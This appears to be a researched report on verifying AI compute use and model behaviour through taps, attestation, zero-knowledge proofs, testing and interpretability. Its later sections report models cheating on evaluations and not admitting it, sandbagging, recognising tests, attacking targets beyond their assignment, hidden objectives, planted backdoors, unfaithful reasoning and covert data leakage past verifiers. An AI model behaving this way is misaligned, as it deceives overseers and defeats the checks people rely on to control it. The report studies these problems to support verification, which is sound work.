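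The storage needed would be large but affordable. The authors consider a site with 100,000 chips of the H100's generation that sends out 200 million tokens a second, each in a separate packet of about 200 bytes. The prover would have to store about 1,260 petabytes (1.26 million terabytes) for each year of traffic. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a site, and more efficient packaging could cut the storage needed by several orders of magnitude. The authors expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a smaller sum for parts.

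The design leaves several tasks to other methods:

- finding undeclared data centres
- making sure that no data leaves the building by another route
- repeating the recorded work and deciding whether the rules allow it
- limiting hidden messages that enter the data centre

The second task matters most, because a single unmonitored connection would defeat the purpose of the device. Inspectors would have to physically monitor the building, so this approach still requires access.

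The device aims to keep the results of a secret job from getting out, but it does not stop the job from running. Its main weakness is that recomputation allows small differences in a model's answers, which a prover could use to carry hidden information. The authors estimate that in the worst case, with 200,000 chips doing nothing but answering queries, this could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact recomputation would largely close this gap, which is a strong reason to want software that always gives the same answer to the same input.

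Taps on the cables between chips could detect a secret job while it was running. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that these taps would cost 0.2 to 1.5 percent as much as the data centre, compared with less than 0.01 percent for taps at its edge. Traffic between chips is so heavy that the taps would probably record only random samples. Passive splitters do not work on the copper cables that connect chips over short distances, and Cankaya expects that equipment for tapping copper would take at least a year to reach manufacturing.

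### Making the totals add up

Compute accounting is another way to look for missing records. Baker and colleagues describe a system in which sensors, such as power meters, provide an estimate of how much work the chips did in total. The verifier adds up the declared workloads, confirms a sample of them by recomputation, and compares the sum with the estimate:

unexplained compute = estimated total − declared work

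This resembles the accounts that nuclear inspectors keep, but it counts FLOP instead of kilograms of plutonium. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the example developer's 20,000 H100s would draw about 28 megawatts when busy. If the developer said that the chips had stood idle for the nine months after its declared run, but the meter had shown 28 megawatts throughout, the developer would have to explain the discrepancy.

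If the developer said the chips had been answering customers' questions, the verifier would have to estimate how much power and chip time that work should have taken. Those amounts depend on the chips' efficiency, which varies with the job and with how well the software uses them. Baker and colleagues list this estimate among unsolved research problems, along with designing suitable sensors and enclosures that the prover cannot tamper with unnoticed.

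The same percentage error leaves more computation in doubt at larger sites. For the example developer's 20,000 chips, an error of 10 percent over a year would leave 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in doubt, a quarter of the limit in the example rule. With 100,000 chips, it would leave 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in doubt, more than enough for a forbidden run. As at the plutonium plant, a verifier would supplement the yearly total with other checks. It would compare power, traffic and declared work over short periods, when a large training run would stand out more clearly.

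### Telling training from inference

Traffic between chips distinguishes training from inference better than power readings do, because chips training a model together must repeatedly combine their gradients. Taps that cover the connections a secret training run would need can effectively rule out such a run.

Recomputation is a more direct test. If the developer declares that its chips only answered queries, the facility can recompute a random sample of the answers. If the results match the original answers, and the declared queries account for nearly all the chips' time, the chips had little time left for training. One goal of the MIRI design is to distinguish inference from training.

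Shavit found no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training a model or doing an unrelated job, such as climate modelling. He concluded that some chips would have to be exempt at first, so the verifier could draw conclusions only about the rest. Training is also becoming harder to distinguish from inference, because developers increasingly train models by having them attempt many problems and rewarding the successful attempts. Much of that training consists of the model writing answers, which is inference. To classify it correctly, a verifier would need to know what happened to the answers and whether the weights changed afterwards.

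A verifier could therefore probably tell the two apart at a site with good taps, complete records and working recomputation. Nobody has yet published a demonstration of this on a large cluster.

### What engineers have built so far

In July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing frontier AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on one rack of H200s. It hopes such systems will be able to prove, among other claims, that a set of chips is doing only inference.

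In *Network Traffic Hashing*, Amodo also tested whether ordinary equipment can hash traffic fast enough to keep up with a 400-gigabit link, which carries about 50 gigabytes a second. One server with a 32-core processor kept up when packets were 1,500 bytes or larger, but fell behind when they were 512 bytes or smaller. A specialised network processor from Nvidia reached only 162 gigabits a second. The fastest methods also use a secret key, which may not suit a device whose hashes the prover must be able to check. The one keyless method tested kept up only with packets of 9,000 bytes.

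The speed is already close to what the edge of a large site would need. Cankaya and colleagues' 100,000-chip example sends out about 40 gigabytes a second, although in packets of only about 200 bytes unless the operator groups the tokens. Inside a data centre, a single link between racks can run at 800 gigabits a second, and links twice as fast were arriving in 2026. Putting a server on every link would take up a lot of space, so Amodo plans to try smaller programmable chips.

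The gateway device is at an earlier stage. When its designers published, they had not yet tested it in hardware, and their software simulation ran at about 39 megabits a second, roughly 8,000 times slower than their example site would require. Other companies already sell many of the parts, and stock exchanges use similar taps to record trades.

The startup Lucid Computing is running a test site with racks of H100 servers. A government-funded red team, which tries to defeat the checks, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. Its findings should carry more weight than the success rates for DiFR and OVIG, which the methods' inventors reported.

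## Can chips and cryptography prove what was run without revealing it?

A developer must bring its weights and data to a secure facility to have a job recomputed. Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs would let the developer keep them on its own machines. Attestation is a signed statement by hardware about which software it is running. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Attestation is fast, but the verifier has to trust the chip. Zero-knowledge proofs don't require that trust, but they take far more computing.

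### How attestation works

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. Nvidia fuses keys onto the H100 in the factory, according to Ansari. The chip can sign messages with its key, but nobody should be able to read the key out.
2. As the machine starts up, it hashes each layer of software that it loads. Any change to the software would change the hash.
3. The program runs in a protected area, or trusted execution environment. The hardware encrypts this area's memory and shuts out all other software, including the owner's.
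4. The chip signs a report containing the hashes. The program can add data of its own, such as a result.
5. The verifier checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hashes with those of approved software.

If everything matches, the verifier knows that a genuine chip ran the approved program and that this program produced the result. The verifier still needs someone to read the program first, because a hash doesn't show whether the program has mistakes.

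A report from trusted hardware also does not show that a program's input is true. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that fetches a weather report. The hardware can confirm which website the weather report came from, but not whether it is raining. Similarly, a chip could confirm that a developer trained on a file with a certain hash, but not that the developer described the file honestly.

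A report also covers only the chips that signed it, so it cannot rule out an undeclared site.

Ansari wrote in April 2026 that the protected modes of AI chips did not yet support jobs spread over several chips, although Nvidia had said its next generation would. For now, attestation is therefore better suited to small jobs, such as testing a finished model, than to large training runs.

### Testing a model that the tester cannot see

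A tester and a developer each have something to hide. If the developer sees the questions, it can train its next model on the answers. If the tester gets the weights, it could leak them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that keeps both secret:

1. The tester and a regulator agree on the test.
2. A protected area starts up from software that anyone can inspect. It creates a new encryption key and issues a signed report covering the software and the key.
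3. The developer and the tester each check the report. The developer then sends its weights and the tester sends its questions, both encrypted so that only the protected area can read them.
4. The protected area runs the test and releases a single overall score.
5. The hardware signs a statement linking the score to the hashes of the model and the test, and the protected area publishes it in a public log.

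The tester sees the score but not the weights, and the developer never sees the questions. When the developer later offers the model to the public, it can do so from another protected area, which checks that the hash is the same. Each answer then comes with evidence that the model with the published score produced it.

Schnabl and colleagues tried this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

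| Equipment | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, protected | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Ordinary processor, unprotected | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Graphics chip, unprotected | 202 | $0.12 |

Protection slowed the ordinary processor by about 10 percent but more than doubled the cost, because it required a larger machine. Most of the overhead came from using an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip, which the prototype's Amazon system could not protect. The protected test cost about 48 times as much as processing the same number of tokens on a graphics chip. The team expects that a finished version on chips like the H100 could reduce this to about 5 times.

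To fit the model into the protected area, the team also had to round its weights to 4 bits. The rounded model scored 51.4 percent on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9 percent for the 16-bit version on the graphics chip. This could matter a great deal in a safety test, because a rounded model might fail at something dangerous that the full model can do.

An inspectorate could use this method to check compliance with the example rule by confirming that an earlier version of the large model, identified by its hash, had passed the required tests. It would need other evidence that the large model was developed from that version.

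### Adding a second processor

Nvidia designed the H100's protected mode for cloud customers who want to keep their data private. Ansari notes that this mode does not protect the chip itself from physical attack. Under a treaty, the chip's owner is the party most likely to attack it.

Researchers have therefore proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. In the design that *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) sets out, each AI chip shares a sealed enclosure with a "guarantee processor". All data going to or from the AI chip passes through this second processor, which can encrypt it and sign records of it. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and may permanently disable itself. A developer could then use the signed records to support claims such as these:

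- how much compute a training run used, without counting the same work twice
- which data went into the run, identified by hash
- which training methods the developer used
- under what conditions a model is running
- that the chips did *not* do a particular kind of work, because the records account for everything they did

The last claim would be the most valuable for the example developer, whose declared run used less than a quarter of its chips' yearly capacity. If every chip had a guarantee processor, the records would also cover the rest.

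*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests publishing the processor's design so that experts can study it and compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. The processor could also enforce rules, for example by stopping the AI chip unless a majority of governments had renewed its licence. According to Ansari, the designers concede that fully automatic enforcement is unlikely to be feasible, partly because states would see it as violating their sovereignty.

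Nobody has built a working FlexHEG device. The designers are confident that some version is possible, but they expect early ones to compromise on security. Ansari says nobody has published an estimate of how much the guarantee processor would slow the AI chip. He cites an estimate that chip-based controls would take leading firms 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that new chips would need another 4 years to become widespread enough.

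### Who can trust the chip?

With attestation, a verifier that distrusts the developer has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead. A domestic regulator may accept that. China would have good reason to reject a treaty that depended on keys held by an American company, and the United States would probably object to relying on Chinese chips. Researchers have also broken some protected hardware, so a valid signature is not conclusive evidence of what was run.

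The two sides could run the same test on chips from both countries and compare the results. Schnabl and colleagues point out that this makes the result more reliable but also makes a leak more likely. Suppose each country's chip has an independent 10 percent chance of being compromised. There is only a 1 percent chance that both are compromised, so a false result is unlikely to get through. But there is a 19 percent chance that at least one is compromised, and a single compromised chip is enough to leak the weights.

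Trust in a chip also depends on everyone who designed and made it. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) examines the possible points of attack from design to manufacture and the known defences, and finds that no single technique gives enough protection. It recommends several layers of checks, strictest for the chips where an attack would do the most damage. Neutral bodies would carry them out, using methods that let manufacturers share evidence without revealing trade secrets.

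This is probably the right approach, but it requires access to chip factories, which guard their methods closely. The checks would also have to start before production began.

Ansari argues that hardware for treaties should aim for an easier standard and be tamper-evident, so that an attack leaves traces for inspectors to find, as tampering with an IAEA seal does. Inspectors would still have to visit to look for them. A state with specialised laboratories could probably alter a few chips, but altering thousands one by one would be implausibly expensive. He regards a flaw introduced during design or manufacture as the more serious threat, because it would affect every chip in a production run.

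### How a zero-knowledge proof works

Suppose Anna has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. Ben is colour-blind and doubts that they differ. He holds one in each hand, puts both hands behind his back, and either swaps the balls or doesn't. When he shows them again, Anna tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and would be right half the time. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben can be confident that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

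A developer can keep its model's weights secret while proving a claim about the model, such as that it gave a particular answer to a particular question. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains the main steps. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a hash and prevents the developer from changing them later. It then writes the model's calculation as a very long list of equations between whole numbers. Random challenges test whether the developer has numbers that satisfy all the equations.

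Random challenges can also let a verifier check a calculation with much less computation than it takes to repeat it. Multiplying two tables of numbers, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, takes a billion multiplications in the usual way. To check the answer, a verifier can multiply both sides of the claimed equation by a random column of numbers, which takes about three million multiplications. If the answer is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. Proof systems for AI use more elaborate versions of this idea that work even though the verifier never sees the tables.

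The developer has to do far more work than the verifier. AI chips are built for quick, approximate arithmetic, but proofs need exact arithmetic, often with much larger numbers. The proof also has to cover every intermediate result. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) for a 7-billion-parameter model used about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, with the model processed one layer at a time.

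### Proving what a model answered

Proofs of inference have improved quickly. In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues cited an extrapolation that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 18 days, because each new token needed its own proof. Newer systems prove the whole text at once.

The largest published demonstration is FlashProve, which Anthropic and its academic and industry partners released in November 2026. They tested it on a Llama 4 model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second on one H100, and an ordinary processor can check a proof in about 20 seconds, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). At that rate, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds. An earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove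 the same number from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Proving a single request is slower, taking 58.8 seconds for a 1,024-token prompt, according to *Maverick* (2026).

The table compares FlashProve with other recent systems. The teams used different equipment and settings, so the times give only a rough comparison.

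| System | What it proves | Model size (parameters) | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | An answer | 400 billion | 0.009 seconds per token |
| Attestable | An answer | 31 billion | 0.019 seconds per token |
| DeepProve | An answer | 270 million | 0.7–0.9 seconds per token |
| zkLLMPoT | A score on a 512-token text | 13 billion | 131 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | One step of fine-tuning | 3–13 billion | 122–249 seconds |
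| Kaizen | One step of full training | 10 million | 882 seconds |

FlashProve still uses about 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally, and about 94 times as much under the heaviest load tested. It handles only 1,024 tokens (a few pages of text) at a time, and it hides the model's weights but not its architecture. Anthropic used a computer proof checker to verify the underlying protocol, but does not promise that the paper, the checked protocol and the working code all match.

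A more basic problem is that FlashProve proves the answers of a whole-number copy of the model, while companies normally run their models with approximate arithmetic and some randomness. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that the copy's answers can differ from the original's, especially in long texts, and an honest company could not then produce a proof.

Song's alternative checks random pieces of the calculation that the company actually ran, and allows for normal rounding. At the default setting, a company could still skip just under half of the computation without being caught. Lowering that to 10 percent would require checking 2,073 pieces instead of 315, which takes about 6.6 times as much proving. The default would be too loose for a treaty, but it is reasonable for a customer who suspects that a company has swapped in a cheaper model, since a swap would affect nearly every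 piece.

For a regulator, the most useful thing to prove may be a test score. In zkLLMPoT (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to its model's weights before the auditor chooses the test, so it can't adjust the model to suit the test. The developer then proves the model's score. Unlike in the Attestable Audits prototype, the developer sees the questions, so an auditor would need new ones each time. The team estimated how long the method takes by timing separate parts of the calculation and adding the results, using made-up numbers in place of real weights.

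### How far away is a proof of a frontier training run?

FlashProve offers an optimistic starting point. *Sable* (2026) calculates that it takes 0.56 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) of H100 time for each active parameter and token. Training takes about six operations per parameter and token, three times as many as inference. If proving training also took three times as long, the calculation for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would be:

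- 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> (parameters multiplied by tokens)
- 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> × 0.56 × 10<sup>−12</sup> seconds × 3 ≈ 2.8 × 10<sup>13</sup> chip-seconds
- 2.8 × 10<sup>13</sup> ÷ 8.64 million seconds in 100 days ≈ 3.2 million chips

The run itself needs about 29,000 H100s for the same 100 days. Estimates based on training put the overhead of proof much higher. Xia and colleagues put the slowdown for fine-tuning at about 1,000 times. Baker and colleagues estimated in 2025 that proving a full training run would take about 500,000 times as much computing as the run.

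| Basis of the estimate | Slowdown | H100s needed to prove the run in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| FlashProve's speed for inference | 110 times | 3.2 million |
| Measured fine-tuning steps | 1,000 times | 29 million |
| Baker and colleagues' estimate | 500,000 times | 14.5 billion |

Even the lowest figure is close to the number of data-centre chips that Nvidia shipped in 2023, and no developer would agree to that. Proofs could come to need less chip time. FlashProve needs about 54 times less per parameter and token than a leading system from 2024, although some of that gain came from a faster chip. Another improvement of the same size would bring the chip time for a proof down to about twice that of the run, but only if the methods for inference also work for training.

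Proving only a random sample of the steps, as in recomputation, takes less computing than proving the whole run. If a run has a million steps and proving a step takes 1,000 times as much computing as running it, proving 300 steps would take about 30 percent as much computing as the run itself. That would probably expose a developer that had falsified 1 percent of the steps.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, proposes reducing this further by also sampling within each step. Before training, the developer would commit to its data, starting weights and model design. During training, it would publish hashes of intermediate results, while network taps hashed the traffic between servers. An auditor would then pick parts of the run for the developer to prove. The proofs would cover the chips' actual arithmetic rather than a whole-number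 version of it.

They estimate that this would add roughly 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training, not counting the proofs themselves, and that a proof of concept would take about 36 months from June 2026. They have not built the system and list 13 unsolved problems. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, runs split between data centres, or models that use only some of their weights for each token. Many frontier models use at least one of these.

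The taps are there to stop a developer from inventing a consistent set of records for a run that never happened, but they make physical access necessary again.

### How ready are these methods?

Ansari rated 20 hardware-based methods in April 2026. The ratings most relevant here are:

| Method | Rating |
|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Deployable now |
| Attestation with existing commercial hardware | Near-term |
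| Attestation that could withstand an attack by a state | Needs research and development |
| Attestation of AI workloads | Needs research and development |
| Proof of training | Needs research and development |
| FlexHEG | Needs research and development |
| Training runs that start only with several parties' cryptographic approval | Speculative |

"Near-term" means engineers could build the method without fundamental research. "Needs research and development" means the method looks technically plausible but has no working prototype. FlashProve came out after these ratings, but it proves inference, so it does not change the rating for training. Ansari concludes that the methods a treaty most needs are also the least mature.

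One way to find out how attestation holds up in practice is to pay people to attack it, as the red team at Lucid's test site will do. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project on two servers with 16 H100s between them. The system will try to verify where the chips are, how their owner is using them and which model they have loaded, with attestation providing the evidence about the model. Lucid has set these targets:

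- estimate compute from power readings to within 10 percent on H100 benchmarks
- detect any unauthorised move of the chips
- detect network traffic above approved limits
- fix every security flaw rated high or critical that the testers find

The red team's independence is important because Lucid sells verification products of this kind. The targets are modest. Lucid sets no required success rate for identifying the loaded model, and a 10 percent error in measuring compute would leave too much in doubt at a large site. Lucid says that the system is not good enough for a treaty and that nobody has worked out how to expand it to a large data centre. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would need about 1,800 times as many chips as the testbed has.

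## Can code, weights or training records show how a model will behave?

Code, training data, weights and logs each help a verifier with only part of judging how a model will behave. This is true even if the developer hands over everything it has and the checks described so far have established how much computing it did and what its chips ran.

| Material | What it can show | What it leaves open |
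|---|---|---|
| Training code | The model's design and the training methods | What the model learned |
| Training data | What the model could have learned from | Which data produced a given behaviour |
| Weights | How the model responds to any input the verifier tries | How it responds to all the others |
| Training logs and checkpoints | What the training rewarded, and when a behaviour appeared | Why it appeared |
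| Usage logs | What the model has done for real users | What it will do in new situations |

The weights determine how the model responds to every input, but nobody can tell what those responses will be just by reading several hundred billion numbers.

### What a code review can find

In ordinary software, programmers write a rule for each case, so a reviewer can find the line that approves or refuses a loan. The code that trains a language model instead describes how to adjust the weights after each guess. The same code could produce a polite assistant or an abusive one, depending on the data.

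AI has made reviewers of ordinary code much more effective. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a trial on 21 known logic bugs, which are places where a program breaks a rule it should follow. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 reviewed the code and found 11 of them when it had to work out the rules itself, and 20 when researchers told it which rule to check. Newer models do better, although they have memorized some of the older bugs from training. Of nine bugs that no model had memorized, Claude Mythos 5.2 found five without being told the rule.

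A reviewer checking training code does far better with a precise rule than with one like "The model must not help anyone build a weapon", which no line of the code satisfies or violates.

Code review can reveal banned training methods and can also show an inspectorate whether the model's design keeps its reasoning in readable text. Redwood Research (2026) wants AI companies to report regularly on how far their designs let models reason or communicate without text, and to have outsiders verify those reports.

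Reviewers can also look for faults in the verification equipment itself. Anthropic's method found a flaw in Caliptra, a design for the part of a chip that checks the chip's start-up software. Attestation depends on parts like this one, and the flaw could have let it run unverified software.

### How much can testing prove?

A verifier with the weights can run the model and see what it does, but cannot try every input. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10<sup>5000</sup> possible inputs of 1,000 tokens. A billion computers, each running a billion tests a second since the Big Bang, would have tried fewer than 10<sup>36</sup> of them.

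The verifier has to take a sample, as it does with computing records. If the model fails on a fraction *p* of inputs, the chance that *n* random tests all come out clean is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that the tests leave plausible:

95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The table applies this to a service that answers a billion requests a day.

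| Tests without a failure | Failure rate the tests cannot exclude | Possible failures a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1,000 |

So a developer could truthfully report 10,000 clean tests for a model that fails 300,000 times a day. That failure rate might be acceptable if a failure means a rude answer, but not if it means usable instructions for a weapon. People who want such instructions also keep looking for a request that works, rather than sending requests at random, and can share one once they find it.

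The formula holds only if the tests are a random sample of what the model will meet in use. Small differences in wording can change the results a great deal. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra through simulated hacking exercises to see whether it would attack targets outside its assignment. The model completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. When the testers stated that anything not on the list was out of bounds, the rate fell substantially. Each rate is accurate for the wording tested, so a regulator who wanted to know how the model behaves in offices would first have to find out how office workers word their instructions.

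Asking each question once can also make a model look better than it is, because its answers can vary from one try to the next. A model that refuses a dangerous request nine times in ten will probably pass a single try, but if the tries are independent, it has only about a 35 percent chance of refusing all ten times. Safety testers care about the worst answer as well as the usual one, so they should repeat and vary their questions too.

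Tests for dangerous abilities have a different weakness, which is that failing one doesn't prove the model lacks the ability. If a model designs a working nerve agent once, the tester knows that it can. If it fails, the tester may have asked badly or allowed it too little computation. Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity* says that most testing of ordinary software can likewise show that defects are present but cannot prove that they are absent. The example rule depends on showing that an ability is absent, which is harder, because an earlier version of the model passes by failing to do something dangerous.

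### Can mathematics replace testing?

Formal verification proves that a program meets a mathematical statement of what it must do for every input in some range, without testing the inputs one by one. A small program called a proof checker checks each step of the proof. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that this makes it safe to let AI write the proofs, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI has to try again.

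Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports success with this approach on 123 open-source software libraries. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of the libraries. The proofs cover 239 test programs that use the libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that each program will finish without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its own checks, for any of the more than 10<sup>150,000,000</sup> possible inputs under 64 megabytes. The project took a few weeks.

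The guarantee applies to a simplified model of one type of computer running one task at a time, and it doesn't rule out other kinds of bug. But no amount of testing could have provided the same guarantee.

A neural network is also a program, so mathematicians can prove things about it. In 2017 a Stanford team proved things about a set of networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. Each had five inputs and 300 artificial neurons, and the team could state in numbers what the network should advise when another aircraft was at a given distance and angle.

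Frontier models are many millions of times larger. Better methods may eventually cope with the size, but the lack of a formal rule to check a model against is probably a more lasting problem. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that someone has to write a formal specification before AI can verify a program against it. "Does not crash" is easy to specify, but nobody knows how to write "does not help a terrorist" as a formula about tokens. A regulator could define a harmful answer as one that a second AI model flags, but the proof would then be only as reliable as that model's flagging.

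For now, an inspectorate would get more from proofs about the software around a model. For example, it could ask for a proof that the program running a secret test releases only the final score, or that a network tap hashes every packet it receives.

### Can a developer hide a behaviour from someone who has the weights?

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove mathematically that some of a model's behaviour can, in some cases, be hidden from anyone who inspects it. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for deciding on loans. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get a loan approved by slightly changing the application. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds that it works well.

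The paper proves two results about classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories:

- **If the inspector can only ask questions**, a trainer can hide a backdoor in any classifier. Without the key, nobody could feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original give different answers.
- **If the inspector has the weights and the training data**, a trainer can still hide a backdoor in certain simple classifiers. No efficient program can distinguish the altered model from an honestly trained one.

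Both results assume that no computer can solve certain mathematical problems in a reasonable time. Modern cryptography relies on similar assumptions.

The result for inspectors with full access rules out a general promise that such access will always be enough. However, it covers only two simple kinds of model, both very different from frontier language models, and it doesn't show that any existing model has a backdoor. It also poses a problem for formal verification. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a model for which every input has a slightly altered version that fools it can be indistinguishable from a model without this weakness, so no efficient inspection could reliably approve one and reject the other.

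One remedy they consider is that the bank could demand proof that the company followed an agreed training procedure, using random numbers the bank trusts. Shavit's proposal that developers start from random weights that a verifier can regenerate would help in a similar way. Such proof works when the company supplies only computing power. The problem is much harder when the company also supplies the expertise, as a frontier developer does, because an accurate record of the training does not show that the procedure itself was harmless.

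*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that an inspector could reconstruct a backdoor planted only through the labels on training examples. The model had to learn the secret rule from those examples, so an inspector with the weights and as many examples could learn it in the same way. A rule too hard for the inspector to learn would also have been too hard for the model, so the backdoor would not work. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 billion to 9 billion parameters and found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction.

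However, the inspector needs examples that trigger the backdoor, and the weights alone do not provide them. The proof also does not cover other ways of planting a backdoor, and Kaneko cites work from 2024 and 2025 in which backdoors planted in those ways stayed hidden. His result should therefore be more reassuring to a company that fears outsiders have tampered with its data than to a state that distrusts the developer.

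### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research tries to work out what a model's internal calculations mean. In the best-known trial of interpretability as an inspection tool, researchers trained an Anthropic model to pursue a goal it would not admit to (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). The model tried to please the automatic scoring systems used in training by exploiting their supposed quirks, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes.

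Four teams had three days to find the model's goal, which they had not been told. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three succeeded. They used interpretability tools that pick out concepts in the model's calculations, searched the training data, and questioned the model in unusual ways. The fourth team, which could only question the model, failed.

This is good evidence that inspectors should ask for more than chat access to a model. But the teams knew there was something to find, and the training data included documents describing the quirks, which a developer with something to hide would be unlikely to leave for inspectors.

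*AuditBench* (2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale, using an AI agent to audit 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour among them. Models that had learned a behaviour from documents describing it were easier to detect than those that had learned it from examples. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only put questions to the model. The advantage of the three successful teams in 2025 may therefore have owed a lot to the training data.

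AISI ran another such game to evaluate ten ways of detecting "sandbagging", which means a model doing worse on a test than it can, and published the results in December 2025. The inspectors could not reliably distinguish the sandbagging models from models that were not sandbagging. Briefly training a sandbagging model on correct answers brought out its full ability, but this sometimes improved the other models too, so a higher score did not prove sandbagging.

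A treaty body would also need both sides to accept what an interpretability tool found. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* notes that interpretability research has not yet produced findings that its own researchers generally accept. An inspector who reported a suspicious pattern in a rival's model could expect a long argument about what it meant. Interpretability is therefore more useful now for deciding what to test next than for proving a breach.

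### Models that recognise tests

The statistics of testing assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use, but that assumption is getting weaker. OpenAI found that six of its models wrote that they might be under evaluation in 57 to 83.7 percent of runs of one test, depending on the model, but in only 4.6 to 23.5 percent of the real coding sessions it examined, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that possibility in 96 percent of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

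A model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. If it does, a verifier who runs 10,000 tests without finding a problem learns only how the model behaves when it suspects a test, and running another million would not help. The most direct remedy is to build tests from real work. OpenAI did something like this when it ran GPT-6 Astra on a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, where the model produced about half as many serious warning signs as its predecessor. An outside verifier could do the same only if the developer shared its usage logs, which contain customers' secrets.

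Models also cheat on tests, which makes them look more capable than they are. AISI tested five leading models 475 times each, and all five sometimes cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). For example, they looked up answers online or probed the grading software. More capable models did not cheat more often. AISI treats its counts as minimums because its monitor may have missed some cases.

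Asking the models about it afterwards was a poor check, because less than half the time did they both name what they had done and call it wrong. A model's opinion of its own conduct can also have little effect on what it does next. Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that in another AISI study, Anthropic's Mythos 5 agreed that attacking a target would be harmful and then carried on with the attack. Inspectors may find it worthwhile to interview engineers, but a model's answers are much weaker evidence.

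### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning has been one of the best sources of evidence about them. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, found that a monitor that reads the reasoning catches more misbehaviour in practical settings than one that sees only the actions. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. The monitor is usually another AI model, because no human staff could read so much text.

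A model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of how it reached its answer. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 39 percent, according to Exame. This measure may understate how faithful the reasoning is, because a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, researchers using other measures judged more than half of the supposedly unfaithful explanations to be faithful.

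AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reported that some are weakening faster than AISI expected in May.

Models need to write down less of their working than they used to. AISI gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the hardest that any earlier model had solved would take about six. A monitor that reads only text would have nothing to read while a model solved problems that hard.

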